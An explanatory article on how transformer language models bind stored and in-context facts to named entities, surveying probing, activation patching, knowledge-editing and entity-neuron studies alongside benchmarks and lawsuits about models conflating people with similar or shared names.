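# How language models bind facts to entities and why similar entities get conflated

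## What does it mean for a language model to bind a fact to an entity?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Given "Vladimir Mayakovsky died in", a good model puts most of the probability on "Moscow", where the Russian poet died in 1930. Given "Vladimir Bukovsky died in", it should favour "Cambridge", the English city where the Soviet dissident and writer died in 2019. To get both right, the model has to bind each fact to its entity. An entity is a particular person, place, organisation or other thing that facts can be about. A fact links an entity to an attribute, such as its place of death, through a relation, such as "died in". Conflation is the error of giving one entity another's attribute, or of treating two entities as one.

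Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have tried to find out how binding works and where it can fail. To understand their findings, readers need to know something about how a model gets from a name to a prediction.

### From a name to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Names are often split into several tokens. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, and other models split the same word differently. "Mayakovsky" could easily be split into several fragments, and "Bukovsky" might share the last one.

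Each token then receives a vector, a long list of numbers, from a lookup table. This vector is the starting point of the token's residual stream, the running vector at that position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). If one leaves out a normalisation step, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, the whole layer comes down to two additions:

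x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it scores the current token and all earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream. Because attention never uses later tokens, the vectors at "Vladimir" in "Vladimir Mayakovsky died in" are the same as they would be if "Bukovsky" came next. The vectors can first differ at the first surname token that differs. The model has to predict a city at "in", but the starting vector there contains nothing about either man, so the information that identifies him must arrive through attention.

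The MLP layer works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out a common reading of it as a memory with keys and values:

MLP(x′) = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + …, where nᵢ = g(x′ · kᵢ)

Each key kᵢ is a pattern, and g is a fixed non-linear function. The better the incoming vector matches kᵢ, the more strongly the corresponding neuron responds, and the more of the value vᵢ the layer adds to the residual stream. On this reading, the vector at the end of "Mayakovsky" might match keys whose values push the stream towards "poet" or "Moscow". The layer's output is a sum over thousands of neurons, so no single neuron needs to hold the whole fact.

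After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. To write a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

### Facts in the text and facts in the weights

Lincroft and colleagues point out that in each run, a language model can draw only on the text of the prompt and on its weights, the numbers that training has fixed. A fact can come from either, and the binding problem differs depending on the source.

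*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) illustrates in-context binding, in which a model links entities to facts given in a text. In its example, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's home city. The weights hold no fact about this Bob, and if the text swapped the two countries, the same weights would have to produce Paris instead of Bangkok. So the link between person and country has to be in the activations, the vectors that the model computes afresh for each text. These vectors have to encode who lives in which country, not just which names appear, because both versions of the text mention Alice, Bob, France and Thailand.

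The questions "Where did Vladimir Mayakovsky die?" and "Where did Vladimir Bukovsky die?" don't mention a city, so the model has to answer from facts it learned in training and stores in its weights. Those weights are the same for both questions, and only part of the surname differs. The model must turn that small difference into internal states distinct enough to produce different answers.

Real questions often require both facts from the text and facts stored in the model's weights. Feng and Steinhardt's text links Bob to Thailand but never mentions Bangkok, so the model has to recall the capital from its weights. If it answers "Paris" for Bob, the binding probably failed, since Paris is the right answer for Alice. If it answers "Hanoi", it probably recalled Vietnam's capital instead of Thailand's. The text and the weights may also disagree, as in a novel where Mayakovsky emigrates and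 dies in Cambridge. A model answering questions about the novel should follow the text.

### Four kinds of conflation

The word "conflation" covers errors that look alike in the output but start from quite different inputs.

| Kind | Example | A conflated answer | What could keep the two apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name | Mayakovsky the poet and *Vladimir Mayakovsky*, his verse tragedy of 1913 | The play dates from 1893 (the poet's year of birth) | The surrounding words |
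| Look-alike names | Mayakovsky and Bukovsky | Bukovsky died in Moscow | Part of the surname |
| Related entities with different names | Mayakovsky and Semyon Kirsanov, a younger poet who was his apprentice | Mayakovsky was born in Odessa (Kirsanov's birthplace) | The whole name |
| Swapped attributes within one text | Alice and Bob | Bob lives in Paris | The pairing that the text states |

We have no reason to assume that one mechanism produces all four. When two entities have the same name, its tokens don't distinguish them, so the model depends on context to choose between them. Look-alike names differ only slightly, so the problem may be in the step that combines a name's fragments into a representation of one person. Kirsanov and Mayakovsky are spelled very differently, so if a model confuses them, the cause is more likely what it has learned about two Soviet poets who moved in the same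 circles. A model can also swap Alice and Bob when they are invented people about whom its weights store nothing, so stored facts alone can't explain that error.

Still, several kinds of binding may share some mechanisms. A model has to represent a name whether it then uses a stored fact or a fact from the text, and a poor representation could cause errors in either case.

Actual pairs also don't fit the table neatly. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky share a first name and the end of a surname, but both were also Russian writers. In 1960 the student Bukovsky helped to revive public poetry readings at Mayakovsky's statue in Moscow, so texts about one mention the other. If a model confuses them, the cause could be the spelling, the shared background or the shared contexts. Comparing Mayakovsky with other people can help to separate these causes. The composer Nikolai Myaskovsky has a very similar surname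 but a different profession, and Kirsanov was also a poet but has a dissimilar surname.

If a model answers that Bukovsky died in Moscow, it may be using a fact about Mayakovsky, but Moscow is also a reasonable guess for any Russian writer whose place of death the model hasn't learned. Calling the error a conflation requires evidence that the answer depends on Mayakovsky in particular, and any count of conflations requires the same evidence.

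### Three ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal vectors, while the model stays fixed. To probe for place of death, one would run the model on sentences about many people, save the residual stream at the end of each name, and label each saved vector with the city where that person died. One would then train the classifier on some of the people and test it on the rest. Repeating this at each layer shows where the information becomes readable, but not whether the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues rate the causal strength of probing as weak for this reason, and recommend control tasks and follow-up interventions. A probe could score well on Russian writers by associating Russian-looking names with Moscow, and it would then fail on Bukovsky, the case of interest. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model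 may hold the information in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run of a model with a vector from another run, to see what the vector causes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which applies directly to the two Vladimirs. An experimenter runs the model on "Vladimir Bukovsky died in" and saves its vectors, then runs it on "Vladimir Mayakovsky died in" but overwrites one vector, such as the residual stream at the last surname token in one layer, with the saved one. The experimenter then checks whether probability has moved from "Moscow" to "Cambridge", and repeats the test for other layers and positions. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests, since pairing the Mayakovsky prompt with the Bukovsky one varies the entity, whereas pairing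 it with "Vladimir Mayakovsky was born in" would keep the entity and vary the relation.

Reading a vector can give a different result from testing what it causes the model to output, as an example from Lincroft and colleagues shows. They took the layer-20 vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and converted it into vocabulary scores, a method of reading that needs no trained probe. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. But when they inserted the same vector into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from Rome to Paris.

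The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Restoring a vector from an intact run to a corrupted one tests whether that vector is sufficient to recover the right answer, while putting a corrupted vector into an intact run tests whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the results can disagree. If either of two components can supply the answer, corrupting just one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. Both look insufficient when the answer requires the two together, because restoring just one doesn't recover it. Transformers contain backup components that take over when others fail, and in one study these compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution.

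A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompt that produced it, and the experimenter's choices can alter it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to interactions, where a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. They ranked attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) by importance, once by patching into intact runs and once by patching into corrupted ones. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On a task that involved larger changes to the names in a sentence, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. These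 results favour using prompts that differ as little as possible, although two names that are spelled similarly need not have similar vectors inside the model.

Patching one place at a time can miss such interactions. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) compared this method with patching two places together in 185 runs on three models. In 171 of them, the interaction they had predicted was more than ten times as visible when they patched both places. The resulting error may be small in some cases, though. When they changed one head in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, the effect of a later head shifted by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run. A patch may also produce the expected answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. Researchers disagree about how common this is, according to the literature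 review in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). Patching is still much stronger evidence of cause than a probe, but a single successful patch does not fully explain how a model finds Moscow.

A knowledge edit changes a model's weights to alter one stored fact. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao et al., 2024) examines a family of editing methods that began with ROME, a 2022 technique. These methods treat the second matrix of an MLP layer as the memory. Here the key is the whole pattern of neuron responses that a name sets off, and the value is the vector that the matrix returns for it. The edit changes the matrix so that the chosen key returns a new value, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible. An edit stays in the model, whereas a patch lasts for one run, so researchers can then ask the model about other entities to see what else has changed.

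Hu and colleagues measured how much the keys of different names overlap, on a scale where 0 means that an edit to one name leaves the other unchanged and 1 means that it carries over in full. In the first layer of each of four models, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky scored above 0.95, and in GPT-J they scored 1.00. The researchers write that if this layer is edited to make Mayakovsky's native language French, the model will also give French as Bukovsky's native language.

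Such a spillover shows that changing the weights for one name affects the other. It does not establish that the model stored the original fact at the site of the edit, because a strong enough new value could override an answer that comes from elsewhere. It also does not establish that the unedited model confuses the two men. Hu and colleagues describe both as native Russian speakers, so a model that did not distinguish them would still get this attribute right for both. Testing for confusion requires attributes on which they differ, such as Moscow and Cambridge. The unedited model may get those right even though the first-layer keys coincide, because the earlier surname tokens still differ and attention in later layers can pass that information forward.

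## Which entities do models mix up, and how often?

Researchers have to look at a model's answers to find out whether it confuses two people, because overlapping keys inside the model don't show that it does. Error rates in the tests below range from almost zero to 100% of the cases in a group. Most of the variation comes from how much information the model has besides the name and whether it may decline to answer.

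### Entities with the same name

Biographies can reveal when a model mixes people up, because it has to collect many facts under one name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the entities that share a name. Each name in this dataset, AmbigBio, belongs to 4.6 entities on average. For each name, a search program fetched five Wikipedia passages, and a model had to write a biography from those passages alone. The prompt included the page titles, which often showed that the passages concerned different people. Even so, Meta's Llama 2 13B combined two Dick Hanleys into one man, with the birth year of the swimmer (1936) and the death year of the Dick Hanley in American football (1970).

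A standard metric, FActScore, misses this error. It splits a text into separate claims and counts the share that Wikipedia supports. Every claim about Hanley is true of one Hanley or the other, so the biography scores 100 per cent. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia entity that best fits the group, and checks the whole group against that entity's page. The gap between the two scores roughly measures how many claims are true of a namesake but not of the person described. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

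| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each namesake. Llama 2 wrote what looked like one biography but combined facts about 1.7 people on average, and its score fell by 16 points once the facts had to fit one person. Model size made little difference. On all 500 names, with automatic scoring, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached a D-FActScore of 86.4 per cent and the 13-billion-parameter version reached 86.0. When the models wrote about just one namesake, they chose the most famous one in only about half of the cases.

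*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tested the same problem with 36,098 questions whose answers differ between entities that share a name. One question asks when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. The documents in the prompt cover Felix Grundy, a senator from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph Grundy, a senator from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B answered that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-4 named both men and gave each his own dates.

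GPT-4 gave complete answers of this kind to 58 per cent of the questions after seeing two worked examples, 20 points more than without them. Some of the remaining answers covered only one of the entities, and others gave a correct date or place without making clear whose it was, so not all of them were conflations. The models could usually find the facts when the prompt contained one document, scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 on a measure that combines recall of the answer with recall of the entity's full name. With documents on several namesakes, none reached 0.5, partly because they left entities out and partly because they failed to attach the answers to the right names.

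Both studies put the facts in the prompt, so they mainly test in-context binding, and their models are now old. The largest body of evidence on stored facts in a recent model is GPTKB 2.0, a knowledge base extracted from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) describe it in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. Their program first asked the model for facts about one entity, the engineer Vannevar Bush, as subject-relation-object triples. It then kept asking for facts about the entities that appeared as objects, until it had 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million entities.

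At each step the program must decide whether a name refers to an entity it already holds. "Munich" usually means the Bavarian city, but as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric it means a 2005 film. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, makes this decision using the new name, the fact in which it appeared, and the names and short descriptions of the five most similar entries. If it finds no match, GPT-5.1 writes a description for the new entity, and a second check compares that description with those of existing entries with exactly the same name. Later requests for facts about the entity include its description.

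The researchers checked samples of 100 cases by hand for false merges, in which two entities become one entry, and false splits, in which one entity gets two entries:

| Error | Entities or mentions with the same name | Entities or mentions with different names |
|---|---|---|
| False merge | 2 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| False split | 0 of 100 | About 5 of 100 |

The most frequent error was treating a name as an alias of the wrong entity. Samples of 100 give only rough estimates, so nine errors are consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 16 per cent. Identical names caused surprisingly little trouble. For instance, the knowledge base distinguishes 309 entities called "Faculty of Law".

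These figures describe a system that supplies context at every step, so they are not error rates for GPT-5.1 when it is given only a name. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski also compared GPTKB 2.0 with a version that treats each distinct string as one entity, and that version conflated 131,990 entities. It merges all entities with the same name automatically, so the figure counts the entities in the knowledge base that share a name with another. GPT-5.1 may have had no difficulty telling them apart.

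In their companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), an automatic judge with web search rated 92.8 per cent of a sample of facts as true when given a description of the subject, and 80.0 per cent when given only the name. Without the description, the share rated false rose from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent. If the judge confuses the film *Munich* with the city, it can easily rate a correct fact about the film as false.

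### Names that look alike

Similar names raise the same difficulty, and the results of one benchmark are easy to misread. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tests five models on people from the Mongol world, whose names survive in many scripts and spellings. Each question gives two names from historical sources, and the model must decide whether they belong to the same person or to different people, or answer that the case is ambiguous. In one pair, both names appear as "Oghul Qaimish" but belong to different people.

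When the models saw only the names, all five scored 0 out of 7 on nearly identical names and 0 out of 5 on identical names that belonged to different people. Chen and Zhang then added a short description of each person from the historical sources, including details such as dates, relatives and offices. With the descriptions, four models answered all of these questions correctly. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, replied "ambiguous" once in each group and got the rest right.

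The scoring counts "ambiguous" as a wrong answer, even though it is the sensible reply to two identical names with no other information, so the five models' zeros don't necessarily mean that they all confuse people with similar names. In the name-only test of 316 pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash made no false merges and were right whenever they chose "same" or "different", so their zeros come entirely from "ambiguous" replies. GPT-5.6 Terra chose "same" or "different" for 115 pairs and was wrong on four. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open-weight model, never replied "ambiguous", and it merged all five pairs of people with identical names.

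Qwen also provides the best evidence that spelling itself can cause a merge. Chen and Zhang gave it 108 pairs of descriptions without names, and it judged 102 correctly. When they added the names, along with labels for language and script, the number fell to 95. All 13 errors were false merges, and in ten of them Qwen had correctly judged the people to be different from the descriptions alone. In four of the 13, Qwen noted a conflict in its written explanation, for example in dates or roles, but still answered "same".

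Seeing the names also corrected three of Qwen's earlier errors, and its overall drop is not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The four other models improved by 6 to 19 percentage points when they saw the names as well as the descriptions. So a shared or similar name can outweigh good evidence in a small model, but the larger models showed no sign of this problem in this test.

A person's name can also resemble the name of a place or thing. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real human names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, differs by one letter from the mineral adamite. The researchers put the names into two-sentence texts that could describe either a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces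 of Adomite" at a work site. They then asked twelve language models to pick out the personal information. The table shows the share of human names that three of the models recognised.

| Model | Common first names | Names close to a place | Names close to an organisation | Names close to a mineral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 98% | 65% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 97% | 68% | 47% |
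| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 87% | 59% | 12% |

The models often gave a name the category of a word it resembled, such as labelling a person as an organisation. Resemblance is one possible reason, but the texts were also deliberately ambiguous, and a phrase like "traces of" suggests a substance whatever word follows it. The models may have done better on names that resemble place names because their texts contained the pronoun "she". Rarity could also matter, since the comparison names were the 200 most popular American first names.

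People also found the texts hard. A survey of 204 volunteers focused on names that models often get wrong, and respondents recognised 66 per cent of the ambiguous names and 97 per cent of the common ones. The models did much better with a hint. When the prompt warned GPT-5-mini about unusual names and included one worked example, its recognition of names resembling a mineral's rose from 58 to 93 per cent. It could evidently distinguish most of these names from minerals, but often failed to do so without the hint.

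In these errors, the model mistakes what kind of thing a name refers to, as when it takes Adomite for a mineral. Giving one person's biography to another is a different error. An example would be placing Bukovsky's death in Moscow because Mayakovsky died there.

### Related entities with different names

A model may mix up two people with quite different names if they often appear in the same texts. James Keene, a former prisoner turned FBI informant whose story inspired the Apple TV series *Black Bird*, says this happened to him. He is suing Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with its search results. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, he alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of being a convicted murderer serving a life sentence.

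Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint that Keene filed on 14 October 2026. He alleges that in May 2025 one Overview cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving life without parole, although the Wikipedia article did not say this. He also alleges that another Overview linked the life sentence to the murders of three women, and that one in June 2026 placed him in Butner, North Carolina.

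The life sentence and the location fit Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison on the FBI's behalf. Hall is serving life without parole for kidnapping at the federal prison complex in Butner. Almost any account of *Black Bird* mentions both men, so Hall is the most likely source of the alleged error. But Hall has no murder conviction, so the statement about three murders would be false about him too. Keene also objects to descriptions such as "former drug-dealing kingpin", which could be exaggerations of his own past rather than details from someone else's.

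In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to proceed, according to Bot Mutiny. Google had argued that Overviews are starting points for research, not statements of fact, and had pointed to a disclaimer that AI may make mistakes. The judge held that the court could not settle at that stage whether the disclaimer had appeared, which the parties disputed. Keene's claims remain unproven. He will have to show actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He says Google apologised privately and attributed the statements to an unknown error by its AI.

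Even if Keene wins, the case may not reveal how the error arose. AI Overviews draw on web pages as well as on a model's weights. The system might have retrieved a page about both men and attached Hall's sentence to Keene, which would be a failure of in-context binding. The error might instead have come from a stored association between the two men, or both causes might have contributed.

A court in Munich went further and found that Google's system had confused two local publishers with other companies suspected of fraud. When users searched for one of the publishers together with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the Overview described the company as known for dubious business practices. The court held Google directly liable on 28 May 2026, as PPC Land reports in *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The ruling is preliminary, according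 to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), and Google plans to appeal, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Here, too, the error may have started with the search. The word "scam" could have brought up pages about the other companies, and the model could then have applied their contents to the company in the query.

### Whose fact was it?

Few of these studies record which entity supplied a wrong fact. Chiang and Lee trace each claim to a Wikipedia entity, and Lee and colleagues match answers to entities in a similar way, but both study namesakes whose facts were in the prompt. Chen and Zhang ask whether two names belong to one person, so their models never have to state a fact that could belong to someone else. Pham and colleagues record the category that a model assigned to a name, but not whether the model was drawing on a particular mineral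 or company. The checks on GPTKB 2.0 count merged entries without testing whether GPT-5.1 itself attributes one entity's facts to the other. None of these figures therefore measures how often a model answers a question about one entity with a stored fact about another that merely has a similar name.

To measure that rate, researchers would need to question models without web search and use a comparison group to see how often a model would guess the same answer anyway. Suppose a model wrongly gives Moscow as the place of death for 30 per cent of little-known Russian writers who died abroad. If the figure is 40 per cent for equally obscure writers whose names resemble the name of someone who did die in Moscow, only the extra 10 points are evidence of conflation.

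## How does a model get from a name to a stored fact?

When a model completes "Vladimir Mayakovsky died in the city of" from stored facts, two positions in the prompt matter most. The last token of the surname is the first place where attention can combine the whole name, and "of" is where the model predicts the next token. Researchers have mostly tried to explain what information the model adds at the surname and how some of it reaches "of".

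The common claim that middle MLP layers hold facts goes back to causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 along with the editing technique ROME. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. The experimenter perturbs the tokens of the name, then restores vectors from an intact run, one location at a time, to see which ones make the model answer "Moscow" again. Meng and colleagues' results pointed to middle MLP layers at the tokens of the name. Tracing shows where information is during a run, which may differ from where an edit can change it. Bau Lab's course page *Factual Association* describes research in which changing weights elsewhere altered the same fact.

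Tracing also leaves open how the information travels to "of". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed it through the largest GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). In their account, early MLP layers add attributes at the last token of the name, the relation reaches the final position, and attention heads then move the requested attribute from the name to that position. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, so their account describes successful recall and bears only indirectly on errors.

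### Joining the pieces of a name

*Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts from Google DeepMind, examined the earliest stage. The researchers asked Pythia 2.8B, an open model, whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. Names are useful for studying this stage because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the sport, so the model has to combine them.

The researchers removed the parts of the model that the task didn't need until they had a simple circuit. In the first two layers, numbered 0 and 1, attention copies the earlier name tokens to the last one. When a name has just two tokens, the result is close to a plain sum:

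x = first("Michael") + last("Jordan")

Here *first* and *last* are two lookup tables, so the same token maps to one vector as a first name and another as a surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn x into a vector that a linear classifier can use to identify the athlete's sport. The researchers tested this circuit by removing attention from layer 2 onwards and all text before the name. The classifier was still right for 85 per cent of the athletes at layer 6, and for up to 94 per cent when the researchers kept more layers.

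The intact model scores 100 per cent by design, because the researchers kept only athletes for whom it put more than half its probability on the right sport. They note that this filter may have let in some lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random for 1,000 unknown athletes, it would be right about 333 times.

A sum is an awkward starting point for telling people apart. Suppose that a neuron responds whenever w · x exceeds a threshold t, and that it responds to two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Then:

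w · (Michael + Jordan) + w · (Tim + Duncan) > 2t

The same four terms can be regrouped:

w · (Michael + Duncan) + w · (Tim + Jordan) > 2t

At least one of the two new sums must exceed t, so the neuron also responds to "Michael Duncan", "Tim Jordan", or both. The two Vladimirs have the same first-name term, so only the surname term can distinguish them. If their surnames also share a fragment, the two sums differ even less.

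Avoiding this problem requires non-linear processing, and the model's processing is only partly non-linear. If a layer were linear, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same vector as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Google DeepMind measured how far the layers depart from that equality. Most of the MLP outputs were 60 to 70 per cent of the way to breaking it completely. The residual stream, which still contains the original sum, went from about 30 per cent after layer 2 to 50 per cent after layer 6. Names that share a token therefore still have related vectors when the lookup is mostly finished. The model got these athletes right, so accurate recall is possible despite this similarity.

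The researchers were less successful in explaining how the MLP layers do the lookup. When they disabled neurons one at a time and checked nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympics. This is evidence against the simplest design, in which single neurons detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and output every fact about him at once, because the same neurons would then matter for all his facts.

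They also considered a two-stage design, in which early layers scramble each name into a vector unlike any other and later layers look up the scrambled version. If the model used a pure form of this design, a probe could not read the sport until the second stage. But the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a marked jump between layers 4 and 5.

Part of that jump comes from a neuron in layer 5 that responds more strongly to baseball players than to others. Disabling it raised the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links". Because a neuron like this responds to hundreds of people, an error involving it would give someone an attribute typical of the group rather than one taken from a particular member. For example, a neuron that responded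 to Russian poets might push the model towards the same city for both Mayakovsky and Kirsanov.

### Adding attributes to the name

Attention never uses later tokens, so the vector at the surname "Mayakovsky" must contain information useful for whatever the rest of the prompt is about, such as his death, his birth or his plays. Geva and colleagues call the process that adds this information "subject enrichment".

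To measure enrichment, the researchers converted the vector at the last name token into vocabulary scores at each layer and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then calculated the share of these that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. The averaged starting vectors of the name's tokens scored only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J, so most of the information came from the layers. Cancelling the MLP outputs in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 lowered the share by about 88 per cent on average, while cancelling attention in the same way lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

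These results show that early MLP layers contribute as well as the middle ones that tracing had suggested. In Pythia, most of the athlete lookup is over by layer 6.

An enriched vector also contains associations that aren't true facts about its subject. Among the high-scoring tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, Geva and colleagues list "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Their measure can't separate facts from other associations, because it counts any uncommon word that appears in the paragraphs. "Moscow" would count as an attribute of Bukovsky, who took part in poetry readings there, even though he died in Cambridge. A high score shows that the vector is rich in associations, but not that the model has linked each one to the subject by the right relation.

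If two names arrived at the same enriched vector, any later component that read only that position would treat them as one person. Similar vectors are a less clear case. Let m be the vector for Mayakovsky and m + d the vector for Bukovsky. If an attention head reads the name through a matrix W, and one leaves out normalisation, its outputs differ by

W(m + d) − Wm = Wd

The head treats the two men alike when Wd is close to zero. This depends on the direction of d as well as its size, so a small d in a direction that W amplifies can separate the men better than a large d that W suppresses. One head could therefore distinguish their places of death while another gave both the same profession. Similar vectors are a warning sign, but predicting conflation also requires knowing which differences the later heads use.

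Attention at "of" can also bypass the last token and read earlier fragments of the surname directly, where the two names may differ more. In the athlete study, however, the most important heads mostly attended to the last name token when they attended to the name at all. *Knowledge in Superposition* found near-identical first-layer keys for the two Vladimirs, but the first layer is only the start of this process, so the finding doesn't show whether the enriched vectors are similar too.

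### Does a single neuron identify an entity?

The athlete study found a diffuse lookup, but Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) more recently found a much more compact one in a single model. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they searched for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond selectively to one entity. The title refers to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person.

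They searched for the cells of 200 popular entities in seven models. For each entity they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They rescaled the activations using 399 general prompts, so that a value z says how far a neuron is from its usual level. Each neuron then received a score:

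S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron with a mean of 10 scores 100 if its standard deviation is 1, but only 20 if its standard deviation is 5. The score favours neurons that respond strongly and steadily whatever the prompt asks about the entity. The highest-scoring neuron becomes the candidate cell. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is somewhat unstable because they used only two prompts per entity.

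In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 99 per cent of the candidate neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. A neuron can rank first without affecting any answer, so the researchers tested the candidates in two ways.

The suppression test multiplies a neuron's activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a normalised measure of recall about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed an automated version of the test, which required a substantial loss of recall about the matching entity without a general breakdown of the model.

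The activation test replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". The experimenters set the vector at X to an average over many entities and then activated one entity's cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, the right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3 per cent of the time. With another entity's cell, or with the average vector alone, the figure was 1.8 per cent. For each entity, the experimenters tried activation strengths between 1 and 200 and kept the best result. This inflates the 63.3 per cent somewhat, but it can hardly explain a gap of this size.

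The other model families gave much weaker results:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of those, cells that passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The activation test in this table uses up to five neurons per entity, but in Qwen2.5-7B a single neuron was enough for 74 of the 75. OLMo's cells passed the test at about the same rate as Qwen's, but far fewer qualified for it, and suppressing a cell in OLMo also affected recall about the comparison entity. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities. The newer Qwen3-8B also had candidate cells in early layers, but their effects were weaker.

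The reason Qwen2.5-7B shows the effect so clearly is unknown. Yona and colleagues suggest that the mix of languages and texts in its training data may explain it, but they didn't test this. Their method could also contribute, because it starts by ranking single neurons and so would miss an entity that a model represents through a pattern across many neurons. The athlete study suggests that Pythia uses such patterns, so the two results may differ because the models represent entities differently.

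In Qwen2.5-7B, most variant spellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top cell, as did "FBI" and the bureau's full name, and "Paris" in several scripts. In the four models from other families, variants kept the same top cell in only 30 to 50 per cent of trials. A cell that responds to several forms of a name appears to represent the entity more than the spelling. But a cell that responds to misspellings of a person's name might also respond to a different person's similar name, which could lead the model to conflate the two.

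In the list of cells for Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the name. But Mexico and New Mexico, which also share an ending, have different cells. The Madrid cell passed the suppression test for both the city and the club, so recall about both depends on it. The model can still use other neurons to distinguish the two, so it doesn't necessarily attribute the city's facts to the club.

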